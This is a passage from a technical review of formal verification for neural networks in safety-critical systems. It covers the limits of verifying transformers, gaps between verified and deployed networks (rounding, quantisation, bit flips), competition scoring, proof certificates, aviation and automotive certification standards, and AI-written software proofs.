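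The reviewers' searches largely missed this work for the same reasons that they missed other machine-learning papers. The paper that introduced MTL-IBP appeared at ICLR, and researchers writing about training have little reason to mention safety-critical systems. A paper describing a software library for certified training did appear in a Springer volume, but shortly after the review's cut-off date, and Newcomb and Ochoa's title filter would have removed it anyway.

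### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their central operation, attention, multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. A verifier can make a ReLU linear by splitting it into two cases, but splitting does not make a product of two varying numbers linear. If each number has a range of width w, even the tightest convex shape around their product can be off by w²/4. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, but no number of splits removes it. The verifier also has to approximate the exponentials and division in attention.

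The two vision transformers in the competition are far simpler than those in use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify small photographs with about 60 percent accuracy. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step, with one easier to verify. The properties allow each pixel to change by one step out of 255.

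α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in 2026, compared with 125 in 2025. These are not overall robustness rates, because the team had already removed images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack succeeded. Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200. That result is difficult to check, since removing the images with known counterexamples leaves few problems on which a false "proved" would be exposed.

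SafeNLP, the benchmark with 1,080 problems, comes closest to verifying a language system. Its purpose is to help a chatbot recognise certain messages, such as a user asking whether it is a robot or a medical question that could lead to harmful advice. It works in four steps:

1. The proposers rewrite each sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, using typing errors, changed words and paraphrases.
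2. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each version into a list of numbers, and the benchmark works with 30 numbers per sentence.
3. The proposers draw the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence.
4. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which could map a new paraphrase to a point outside the box, where nothing has been proved. Counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

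Newcomb and Ochoa's review includes a chatbot monitor by Ferrando and colleagues (2023) that checks the chatbot's messages without analysing the network behind them. It might check, for example, that the chatbot asks for confirmation before it places an order. Such checks can be useful whichever model produces the messages, but they don't prove anything about what the model will write next.

Verification of models that generate text is at an early stage. Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 doesn't yet handle attention or models that produce their output one piece at a time, though they have started work on transformers. In 2026, NeuralSAT's developers published a paper on a new kind of set for GPT models, whose title describes the work as a step towards verifying large ones.

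The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about five million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. At the usual precision for verification, its weights alone would fill 34 GPUs of the kind that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, leaving no room for the bounds. Even with enough memory, a proof about one step would cover only the next word or part of a word. Each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a guarantee about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of steps.

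## Why can a verified system still be unsafe?

A proof covers one stated property of one network, and its reliability depends on the verifier that produced it. A system can pass verification and still be unsafe if the property omits something that safety requires, the deployed network differs from the verified one, or the verifier has a fault. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other two.

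### Properties that miss the hazard

A car's vision network should detect every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to one labelled photograph won't change what the network detects in it.

Local robustness is a weak substitute for safety. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust everywhere, but it misses every pedestrian. Robustness guarantees also cover smaller pixel changes than most of those that occur in camera images. The classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, for example, had guarantees against changes of 1 to 8 steps on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, pixels at the edge of the coat may jump from 20 to 240.

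One response is to model the changes that weather and lenses cause. DeepCert (Paterson and colleagues, 2021) does this for haze, blur and contrast. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, it writes constraints that link each original pixel to its altered value and to the strength of the change. The solver Marabou then determines whether any strength up to a limit can cause a misclassification. A simple model of white haze shows what this adds:

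new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + t × 255

Here t is the thickness of the haze. At t = 0.3, a coat pixel with a value of 20 rises to about 90, a far larger change than any small-noise proof covers. The verifier has only one unknown, t, however many pixels the image has.

The proof still starts from a single photograph, so it doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step later, or a different pedestrian. A uniform haze model also doesn't represent real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

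### Regions in a learned space

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) developed SEVIN, a method for verifying controllers that steer from camera images. It uses a second network to learn how the images vary. Newcomb and Ochoa explain that SEVIN learns a latent space, in which a few numbers represent a whole image. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the controller over regions of that space, which has far fewer dimensions than the images.

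Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar benchmark from the 2025 verification competition. One network takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that represent a distortion, then draws the distorted digit. The distortion is shear, which slants the digit. A classifier reads the drawing, and the verifier must prove that the classifier is correct for every distortion within a set distance of an average one.

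Such regions can include changes that nobody knows how to write as a formula. But as with the taxiway pictures described earlier, someone must show separately that the learned space covers what the camera will see, and testing is the only available way to do that.

### Writing down where the system may operate

The operational design domain has a similar problem. Engineers can usually list the relevant quantities and a range for each, but specifying how the quantities depend on each other is much harder. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. A domain defined only by separate ranges includes combinations that never occur or that are dangerous.

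Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation. They put a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, with value 1 at the condition itself and values close to 0 far away. They combine these functions into a single score:

score(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × …

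Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of the individual functions at x. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a car has records at 20 and 30 metres per second, and each function has a width of 4. At 25 metres per second, both functions return 0.46, so the score is 1 − 0.54² = 0.71. At 45 metres per second, the score is about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.5, 25 is accepted and 45 is rejected, although the car has no record at 25 and nobody has checked that it is safe at that speed.

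Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, using about 622,000 and 386,000 observed states. Experts had already defined the domains of these systems, so the researchers could check the results against them. They set the threshold so that it should exclude at most 10 percent of future conditions like those in the records. More than 99 percent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the records contained no states from large parts of either domain.

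The method handles holes in the data much better than a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses every record. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's domain. The hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of test points from that region, compared with 4 percent for the new method. The new method's rate fell to 0.6 percent when the researchers also supplied examples of forbidden conditions.

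As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, a domain built this way describes where data are plentiful rather than where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous conditions that aren't labelled, those conditions stay inside the domain. The domain is also awkward to use in a proof because the standard query language has no exponential function. An engineer would have to cover the curved region with boxes, which would bring back some of the combinations the method had removed.

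### From the verified file to the running network

A verifier can issue a valid proof about the wrong function if the network changes between training, verification and deployment. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file in the standard ONNX format, and give that file to the verifier. The vehicle may run another version, compiled for its own processor. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that each conversion can change what the network computes. Some exporters record only the operations that happen during one trial run, so they miss any branch the run did not take. Other errors involve the order of an array's dimensions, the padding at an image's edges, or a layer left in training mode. The network still runs and produces plausible outputs despite these errors.

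Errors in the software around the network can also make a verified system unsafe. Suppose the proof assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, but the camera software supplies values from 0 to 255. The proof would then not cover almost any of the images the network receives. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover data processing or the interactions between components.

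George and colleagues' TorchLean defines the network inside Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Engineers can train, run and verify the network from the same definition, without exporting it between steps. TorchLean can also run networks quickly on a GPU through ordinary graphics code, but it doesn't prove that this code matches the definition. George and colleagues list the match as an assumption that engineers must test or justify.

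### Rounding and the order of addition

Even if the file and the running network contain the same weights, they can give different answers. Computers store most network values in 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits. The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 again. Consider a neuron that adds three numbers:

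16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer is 1. A computer that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that cancels the large numbers first gets 1. George and colleagues note that the order of addition on a GPU can depend on scheduling and on which version of a routine the software library selects.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but its proof may still not hold for the deployed computer. Suppose a system adds 1 to two large numbers that cancel each other out. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, it correctly proves that the exact sum is at least 1. The deployed computer may still output 0 if it adds the 1 to one of the large numbers first, because the 1 can be lost to rounding.

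*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász and colleagues, 2025) centres on the distinction between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed computer may produce. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard had already shown in 2020 that numerical error can invalidate claims of robustness.

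Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that detects the hardware it runs on, but a dishonest supplier could build one. In a network built honestly, rounding matters mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 10. The rounding error in that sum is at most about 0.0006, whatever the order of addition. A proof with a margin of 0.01 at that neuron would still hold, but later layers can enlarge the error, so the engineer has to bound it through the whole network.

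TorchLean includes rules for bounding rounding error in this way, as well as an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. Running a network in this model is very slow. In one controller experiment, a training step that searches for counterexamples took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. Results from the model apply to a particular processor only if it performs the same arithmetic in the same order.

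### Quantisation error

Rounding weights to a few bits causes much larger changes. The integer encodings described earlier let a verifier check the quantised network directly, while QEBVerif (2023) bounds how far the quantised network's output can differ from the original's. It first runs a fast analysis that tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If that analysis cannot prove the required bound, a mixed-integer solver determines exactly whether the bound holds.

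Tracking the difference between the original and rounded networks' outputs directly gives much tighter bounds than analysing each network separately. Take a one-weight network, 0.3x, whose weight becomes 0.25 after rounding, with x between 0 and 10. The difference is 0.05x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Analysing the networks separately gives outputs between 0 and 3 for the original and between 0 and 2.5 for the rounded version, which only limits the difference to between −2.5 and 3.

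A bound on how much quantisation changes a network's output can extend an existing proof to the quantised network. If the original output never exceeds 4.2 and quantisation moves it by at most 0.5, the quantised output never exceeds 4.7. In a classifier, one score can fall by 0.5 while another rises by 0.5, so the proof transfers only where the winning score leads by more than 1. The bound also applies only within the chosen input region, and a small deviation doesn't make the quantised network safe if the original was unsafe there.

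### Bit flips in memory

The stored weights can also change after installation, for instance when cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit adds about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent raises the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Samadi and colleagues (2024) examined bit-flip faults in a collision-avoidance network. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, they flipped one or more bits in randomly chosen weights and used Marabou to find which safety properties the damaged network violated. They also looked for the threshold at which a changed weight breaks a property.

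Each answer from Marabou covers every input in the property's region, but only for the fault that the researchers inserted. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and constants, or 416,000 bits. Checking every single-bit flip would take 416,000 runs per property, and checking every pair of flips would take about 87 billion. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 4.4 billion possible single-bit flips.

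A verifier could instead allow each weight to vary within an interval, as NNV3 does. This works for shifts of a fraction of a percent, but not for a jump to 10³⁸. Engineers can handle large jumps more easily outside the network, using memory that corrects single-bit errors or regular checks that the stored weights have not changed. The proof then depends on that protection, so the safety argument has to include it.

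### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The rounding problem appeared at VNN-COMP in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on the developers' hardware but not on the scoring machine. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier competitions.

It mattered because of how the organisers settle disagreements between tools. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports "proved" and another reports "violated", the second must supply its counterexample, and the organisers run that input through the network themselves. If the output breaks the property, the "proved" answer is wrong and scores minus 150 instead of plus 10, which cancels fifteen correct answers. Otherwise, the tool that reported the violation is wrong.

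Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.5 and a counterexample gives an output of 1.4999995 on the scoring machine. The exact output might be just above 1.5, with rounding hiding the violation, or it might really be 1.4999995. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring an actual violation and then also accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth | Fall in accepted "proved" answers |
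|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every tool, the number of wrong answers rose by as much as the number of accepted "proved" answers fell. The extra errors are therefore "proved" answers that were marked wrong because the looser rule accepted a near-miss counterexample. Some of these answers may be correct in exact arithmetic, so the extra errors can't all be assumed to be bugs. The change still made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking.

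Both results show why engineers should be wary of narrow margins. If a property holds or fails by less than a millionth, neither the proof nor the counterexample reliably predicts what another machine will do.

### Problems with known answers

Under the competition rule, a tool that wrongly reports "proved" still receives 10 points if nobody finds a counterexample. This risk is greatest on the hardest problems, because there may be no second answer to compare it with.

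Test problems with known answers expose faults in verification tools that would otherwise go unnoticed. Edoardo Manino designed the logic puzzles in the 2025 competition for this purpose. The organisers know which puzzles have solutions, so any wrong answer must come from a fault in the tool. But the networks used for these puzzles have only one hidden layer and do not resemble trained networks.

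SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks trained to violate the property being checked at certain inputs. Its developers choose these inputs and make them hard for standard attack programs to find. Since a counterexample is known to exist, a verifier that reports the property as "proved" must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers, but a verifier that passes it may still have bugs.

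### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou's certificates, which let a second program check its "proved" answers, contain a contradiction for every case the solver considered. They become very large because the number of cases can double with each split, and because the solver stores every bound it deduces. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5, even if the solver's previous upper bound was 7. The solver stores this new bound with a proof of it, even though the final contradiction may not need it.

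Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove unnecessary deductions from proof certificates. Their program starts from each contradiction and keeps the bounds that appear in it, then the bounds those depend on, and so on. It deletes the rest and looks for further dependencies it can drop. The best version made certificates 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. Verification took 7 to 20 percent longer.

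Minimising certificates does not make them easier to produce. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that certificates use a lot of memory and that verifiers must switch off any optimisation that the certificate format cannot describe. It proposes running a fast verifier on a simplified network first and generating a certificate only if that succeeds. The paper presents this design without measurements, so how much it would help is unknown.

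The checker also has to be correct, but it is much smaller than the verifier, which makes it practical to verify. One group has built a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, an automated reasoning system, and proved it correct. An engineer who uses this checker no longer has to trust Marabou's search. The certificate still applies only to the property and network in the query, so it offers no protection if either is the wrong one.

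### Agreeing on what the query means

Two correct verifiers can disagree if they interpret a query differently. Roy and colleagues list several ways this could happen with version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language. It had no formal grammar, so developers implemented incompatible variants. It also had no way to state whether a query concerned exact or floating-point numbers. For the neuron that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, the claim "the sum is at least 1" is true for exact numbers but can be false for 32-bit floating-point numbers.

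Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, number types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, another proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. A query can also refer to several networks. Previously, engineers had to merge two networks into one file to compare them, and the merged file was not the one the vehicle would run.

The definition does not fully cover the network, because ONNX, the format for the networks, has no formal definition of its own. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define and leave those parts to be filled in for each ONNX version. An ONNX working group began writing a formal definition for part of the format in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. Until the group finishes, two verifiers can interpret an operation inside the network differently even if they interpret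 the query the same way.

### Verifying parts of the verifier

TorchLean can also check the results of outside verifiers. A fast program computes bounds, and Lean recomputes or checks them against its own definition of the network. For a simple single-layer digit classifier, each check took about 0.03 milliseconds, and the checker confirmed that the classifier was robust on 318 of 360 test images.

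On 30 competition problems that used larger networks to classify handwritten digits, TorchLean's own checked methods proved at most 6, in 14 seconds. An outside program proved 13 in about 8 seconds, but the extra results count as TorchLean proofs only after Lean has checked them. The checks on these 30 problems also depend on an assumption about the computer, because they ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot reason about.

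In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) chose to verify one crucial part of VERAPAK, an existing tool. VERAPAK divides the input region into boxes, sends them to other verifiers, and further divides any box they cannot decide. If the dividing step lost a box that contained a counterexample, VERAPAK could report a false property as proved.

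They rewrote this step in Dafny, a language whose compiler also checks proofs, and proved three things:

- The boxes together fill the original region.
- No two boxes overlap, except at their edges.
- The process eventually stops.

For example, dividing each side of a 10 by 8 rectangle into four must produce exactly 16 boxes with a total area of 80. The program's roughly 100 lines needed another 300 lines of proof, and Dafny checked everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds.

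The proof that the search ends relies on the finite precision of computers. An interval of width 1 can be halved at most 149 times before it reaches the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number. For an image with 784 pixels, that allows up to 116,816 successive halvings along a single branch, which is far too many to guarantee an answer in a useful time.

Davis and colleagues' proof assumes that the outside verifiers are sound and that a sorting routine from a standard library works correctly. It also uses exact numbers, while the real program is written in Python and rounds its results. To check whether the program behaves as the proof says it should, the researchers ran it on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations. Their test allowed relative differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it could have missed differences smaller than that.

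Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic does produce such gaps. If a program uses it to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts by VERAPAK's formula, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no 64-bit number lies between those two values, but the Dafny proof applies to a program without the gap.

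## What keeps these methods out of certified products?

Most proofs about trained networks still come from research papers and competitions. A network that helps fly a passenger aircraft also needs certification, which Tambon and colleagues define as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. The third party must know the requirements and see evidence that the product meets each one, and both are difficult for a trained network.

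### What a certifier asks for

DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars serve as models for certification. Both require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Software that controls the brakes needs far more evidence than software that controls the reading lights.

Suppose one requirement is to sound a warning if an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers link the requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the links backwards, because code without a requirement might do something nobody intended. For the most critical software, DO-178C adds a coverage rule, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough here:

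- low, gear up: warning
- high, gear up: no warning
- low, gear down: no warning

A ReLU network can satisfy the coverage rule after a single test, because its code mainly decides whether a number is above zero, and almost any input makes some neurons active and others inactive. Full coverage of that code provides no evidence about the weights, and engineers cannot trace a requirement to any individual weight.

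Certifiers accept formal proofs in principle. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, explains how engineers can use formal proofs in place of some tests, provided the method is sound. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at the two highest of its four risk levels but does not require it.

The harder problems are in the steps around the proof. The table shows what a trained network changes in several steps from the National Academies' account of safety engineering.

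| Step | With ordinary software | With a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers write down what each component must do | The training examples act as the specification, and they never cover every input |
| Verification | Engineers analyse the code, trace requirements and run tests | For large vision networks, engineers have to rely mainly on tests |
| Validation | Engineers check that the system suits its real surroundings | Nobody can check before deployment that the novelties used in testing resemble future ones |
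| Monitoring | Engineers watch for faults and wear | The component that detects departures from the operating domain may itself be a network that makes errors |
| Changes | Engineers document each change and its effects | Retraining can change every weight at once |

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training gives little weight to rare events. Suppose a network misses 0.1 percent of obstacles on clear days and 20 percent on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1 percent of the test images, the overall miss rate is only 0.3 percent.

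The proposed remedy is to divide the operating domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each. A separate verification team would collect its own data so that it doesn't repeat the designers' omissions. A formal proof could strengthen the evidence for one scenario, but engineers would still have to show that their list of scenarios is complete.

### Early attempts at certification

Tambon and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found no certification method for machine learning. They also described two attempts to consider more than ordinary software faults.

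The first, a car-industry standard called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car braking hard on a motorway because its vision network mistakes a plastic bag for a child. But Tambon and colleagues found that the standard set no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks.

The US Federal Aviation Administration suggested replacing detailed objectives with three "overarching properties":

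- **Intent:** the written description of the behaviour matches what people want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as described under foreseeable conditions.
- **Acceptability:** anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A proof mainly supports correctness, and it doesn't cover hazards that engineers leave out of the description. According to Tambon and colleagues, the scheme was hard to enforce without a clear checklist, and few people seemed to have adopted it.

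Specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF gave a longer list of obstacles in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). They identified seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. The methods in the preceding sections address the last two most directly.

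Delseny and colleagues also limited their study to supervised networks that finish learning before they enter service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification. This limit excludes every agent trained by reinforcement learning, including the collision-avoidance planner that engineers flight-tested behind a guard.

### Where the rules stand

Some of the missing standards have appeared since then. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary, so it helps manufacturers who choose to supply a proof but does not require one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, followed in 2024, as did ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the car industry's safety standards to AI. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI component is safe enough,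 but it does not require formal proof.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance for networks that assist people in 2021, and extended it in 2024 to networks that work in a team with them. The guidance allows formal methods as evidence but doesn't require them. EASA also worked with Collins Aerospace on a 2023 report on this use of formal methods, and in November 2025 it published its first proposal for AI regulations. Since 2019, committees at the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, meant to give machine learning in aircraft an accepted route to approval.

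The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but it does not mention formal proof. Its high-risk duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties mostly do not apply to aircraft and cars, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for those products.

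A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof as evidence, but no regulator has said how much weight it would give one. Two aviation studies in Newcomb and Ochoa's field suggest what such evidence would look like.

### Predicting when a part will wear out

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, examined a convolutional network that they had trained and tested on bearing data to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. Ladner and colleagues explain that maintenance crews can use such estimates to plan repairs, and that pilots could also see them in flight. A certifier would want more evidence for a display that pilots act on than for a planning aid that a mechanic double-checks.

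Kirov and colleagues turned the engineers' requirements into mathematical properties. One is monotonicity, which concerns whether the estimate responds in the right direction as signs of wear develop. Another is stability, which means roughly that a small disturbance in the readings should change the estimate only a little. A simplified version for every possible input is:

for all x and x′ that differ by at most δ, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

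This is hard to verify because both x and x′ can be anywhere. Kirov and colleagues therefore fixed one of the two at a recorded input x₀ from the test data and repeated the check for each such input:

for all x within δ of x₀, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε

They wrote these local properties as linear constraints for an existing verifier. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property but often returns "unknown", with simulations that search for a counterexample.

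The local proofs, even taken together, don't establish the original requirement. If all the test data come from bearings that wore out gradually, a bearing that cracks suddenly could produce readings far from every recorded input, where the proofs don't apply. Kirov and colleagues left the calculation of how much the local version can miss to future work. A certifier would need that figure or a convincing argument that the test data are representative.

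Several tools solved every problem in Collins Aerospace's competition benchmark for the same task, so verification itself is no longer the main difficulty, at least for those networks.

### Measuring where a braking estimate goes wrong

Worn brakes lengthen an aircraft's braking distance, so a network that estimates this distance should never give a shorter one when the brakes get worse and everything else stays the same. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* measures how much of the input space contains violations of this kind of rule by the network. The inputs are "mixed" because some are discrete, such as a brake's condition on a fixed scale, and others are continuous.

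The method uses a mixed-integer solver and repeatedly divides the input range, much like branch and bound. Suppose there is one continuous input, wear, which runs from 0 to 1, and the estimated distance rises with wear except between 0.4 and 0.55, where it falls. The engineer doesn't know this yet. For each part of the range, the solver determines whether the estimate can ever fall and whether it can ever rise. If it never falls, the part is good, and if it never rises, the part is bad. If it does both, the engineer divides the part in two and repeats the check on each.

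| Number of equal parts | Proved bad | Still mixed | Share of the range that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | Between 0 and 50 percent |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | Between 0 and 25 percent |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | Between 6.25 and 18.75 percent |

The true share is 15 percent, and dividing further would bring both limits closer to it. The engineer can stop at any point and still have a valid upper limit.

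This is more useful to a certifier than "violated" alone because it also shows where the faults are. Engineers could have the aircraft use a conventional calculation in the faulty and undecided parts and the network elsewhere. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as support for a certification case.

Two limits affect how far a certifier could rely on it. First, the share of the input space that a fault occupies does not measure how often aircraft will encounter it, so a fault in 0.1 percent of the space could affect many landings if aircraft often operate there. Second, an estimate can be monotone and still be wrong. If the network always gives a distance 300 metres too short, the estimate still rises with wear, but the aircraft runs off the runway.

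### What a proof leaves open

The National Academies list ten research gaps, and only one is about verifying networks. They describe current verification methods as orders of magnitude behind the best perception models and call for more memory-efficient tools for networks as large as VGGNet16. The 2026 competition results for that network show some progress on this gap. However, the proofs in that competition cover only small changes to individual photographs, and the National Academies consider changes such as weather more important for most applications.

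Formal verification can also miss that a network has learned the wrong cue. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A local robustness proof would be unlikely to expose this, because changing each pixel slightly does not remove the snow. Engineers would be more likely to find it by replacing the backgrounds of test images or by examining which parts of an image influenced the answer.

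The National Academies also find very little published guidance on evaluating a whole system that contains a neural network. They distinguish reliability under expected conditions, robustness under slightly unusual ones, and resilience under conditions nobody predicted. Researchers have largely ignored resilience, which is also the hardest of the three to write as a formal property because a verifier needs a description of the conditions.

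Updates are another obstacle. A car will encounter kinds of vehicle that did not exist when its network was trained, so the National Academies want manufacturers to detect these new kinds, collect data and retrain. Each retrained network is a new function, so the old proofs do not apply to it. The manufacturer has to verify it again and check that the properties still cover what the network must now do.

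Newcomb and Ochoa describe one approach, by Guissouma and colleagues (2023). The manufacturer sends several retrained networks to the vehicle, where they run alongside the active one without controlling anything. Monitors check all of them against safety rules written in a temporal logic, and a new version replaces the active one if it proves safer or more robust.

This gives the manufacturer evidence from real roads, but only those the vehicles travelled. The evidence is also mostly open-loop. If the silent network would have steered a metre further left, it never receives the sensor input from that position, so the trial can't show whether its next decision would have corrected the error.

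### Scarce skills and awkward tools

Few engineers can produce a proof, even where one would help. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that combining formal methods with machine learning requires deep technical expertise. In one study they reviewed, by Nuhu and colleagues (2022), a person has to choose the verification settings, which takes expert knowledge and can lead to mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa call for software that selects such settings automatically.

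They also found little discussion of how verifiers would fit into common machine-learning software or the process of installing a network in a product. They recommend well-documented toolkits that plug into PyTorch and TensorFlow, which many developers already use. A missing connection can create a lot of work, as when researchers had to enter quantised networks into Marabou by hand.

Some industrial teams have applied these methods. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from the aerospace company Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested networks that detect faults aboard satellites. They used Marabou to measure how far the inputs could change before a network's output became unstable. Early detection is valuable because satellite repairs are so costly, which helps to justify the effort of verification.

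For other products, cost alone may determine whether these methods are used. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written in partnership with Airbus, notes that some features of object-oriented programming never reached safety-critical software, mainly because their benefits did not justify the extra cost of development and validation. Vidot expects machine learning to have a stronger case because it can perform tasks that conventional programming can hardly handle, such as navigation by camera.

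### Giving network files a precise meaning

A certifier also needs to know exactly which function a network file describes. A group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a formal definition for part of the ONNX format. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, and the software company Critical Software.

Small ambiguities can change a network's output. For example, a network may average each 2 × 2 block of pixels. At the corner of an image, a block may contain one real pixel, with a value of 8, and three zeros added as padding. The average is 2 if the program counts the padding and 8 if it doesn't. If the verifier and the aircraft's software treat padding differently, a property proved by the verifier can fail on the aircraft.

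Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two SONNX papers accepted at conferences in 2026. In the first, the researchers define individual operations mathematically, write a more detailed version of each that can be turned into C code, and prove that the detailed version agrees with the definition.

The other paper covers the order in which a network's operations run. If two branches of a network don't depend on each other, a computer can calculate either one first. The researchers' general definition therefore allows several orders. Their implementation fixes one, and they prove that it follows the definition.

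The result is a reference program for checking faster ones. An engineer would run the same inputs through it and through the optimised software on the aircraft, then compare the answers. This is still testing, not proof, but it gives both parties an agreed answer to test against, which the ONNX format alone does not provide.

### Proofs written by AI

Expertise in formal verification may soon be less scarce for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

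The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers automatically converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. Claude then wrote the proofs for Rocq, a program that checks every step. The proofs total about 180 million lines. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, far more than any team would write by hand.

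These proofs cover ordinary code, not learned weights. Engineers could use the method to prove that the software running a braking-distance network never reads or writes outside its memory, but the network could still underestimate the distance by 300 metres.

The method could still help with the conventional parts of a system that contains a network, such as the software that prepares camera images, the guard that checks the network's commands, and the verifier itself. Proofs like the one Davis and colleagues wrote for part of their verifier should now take much less work.

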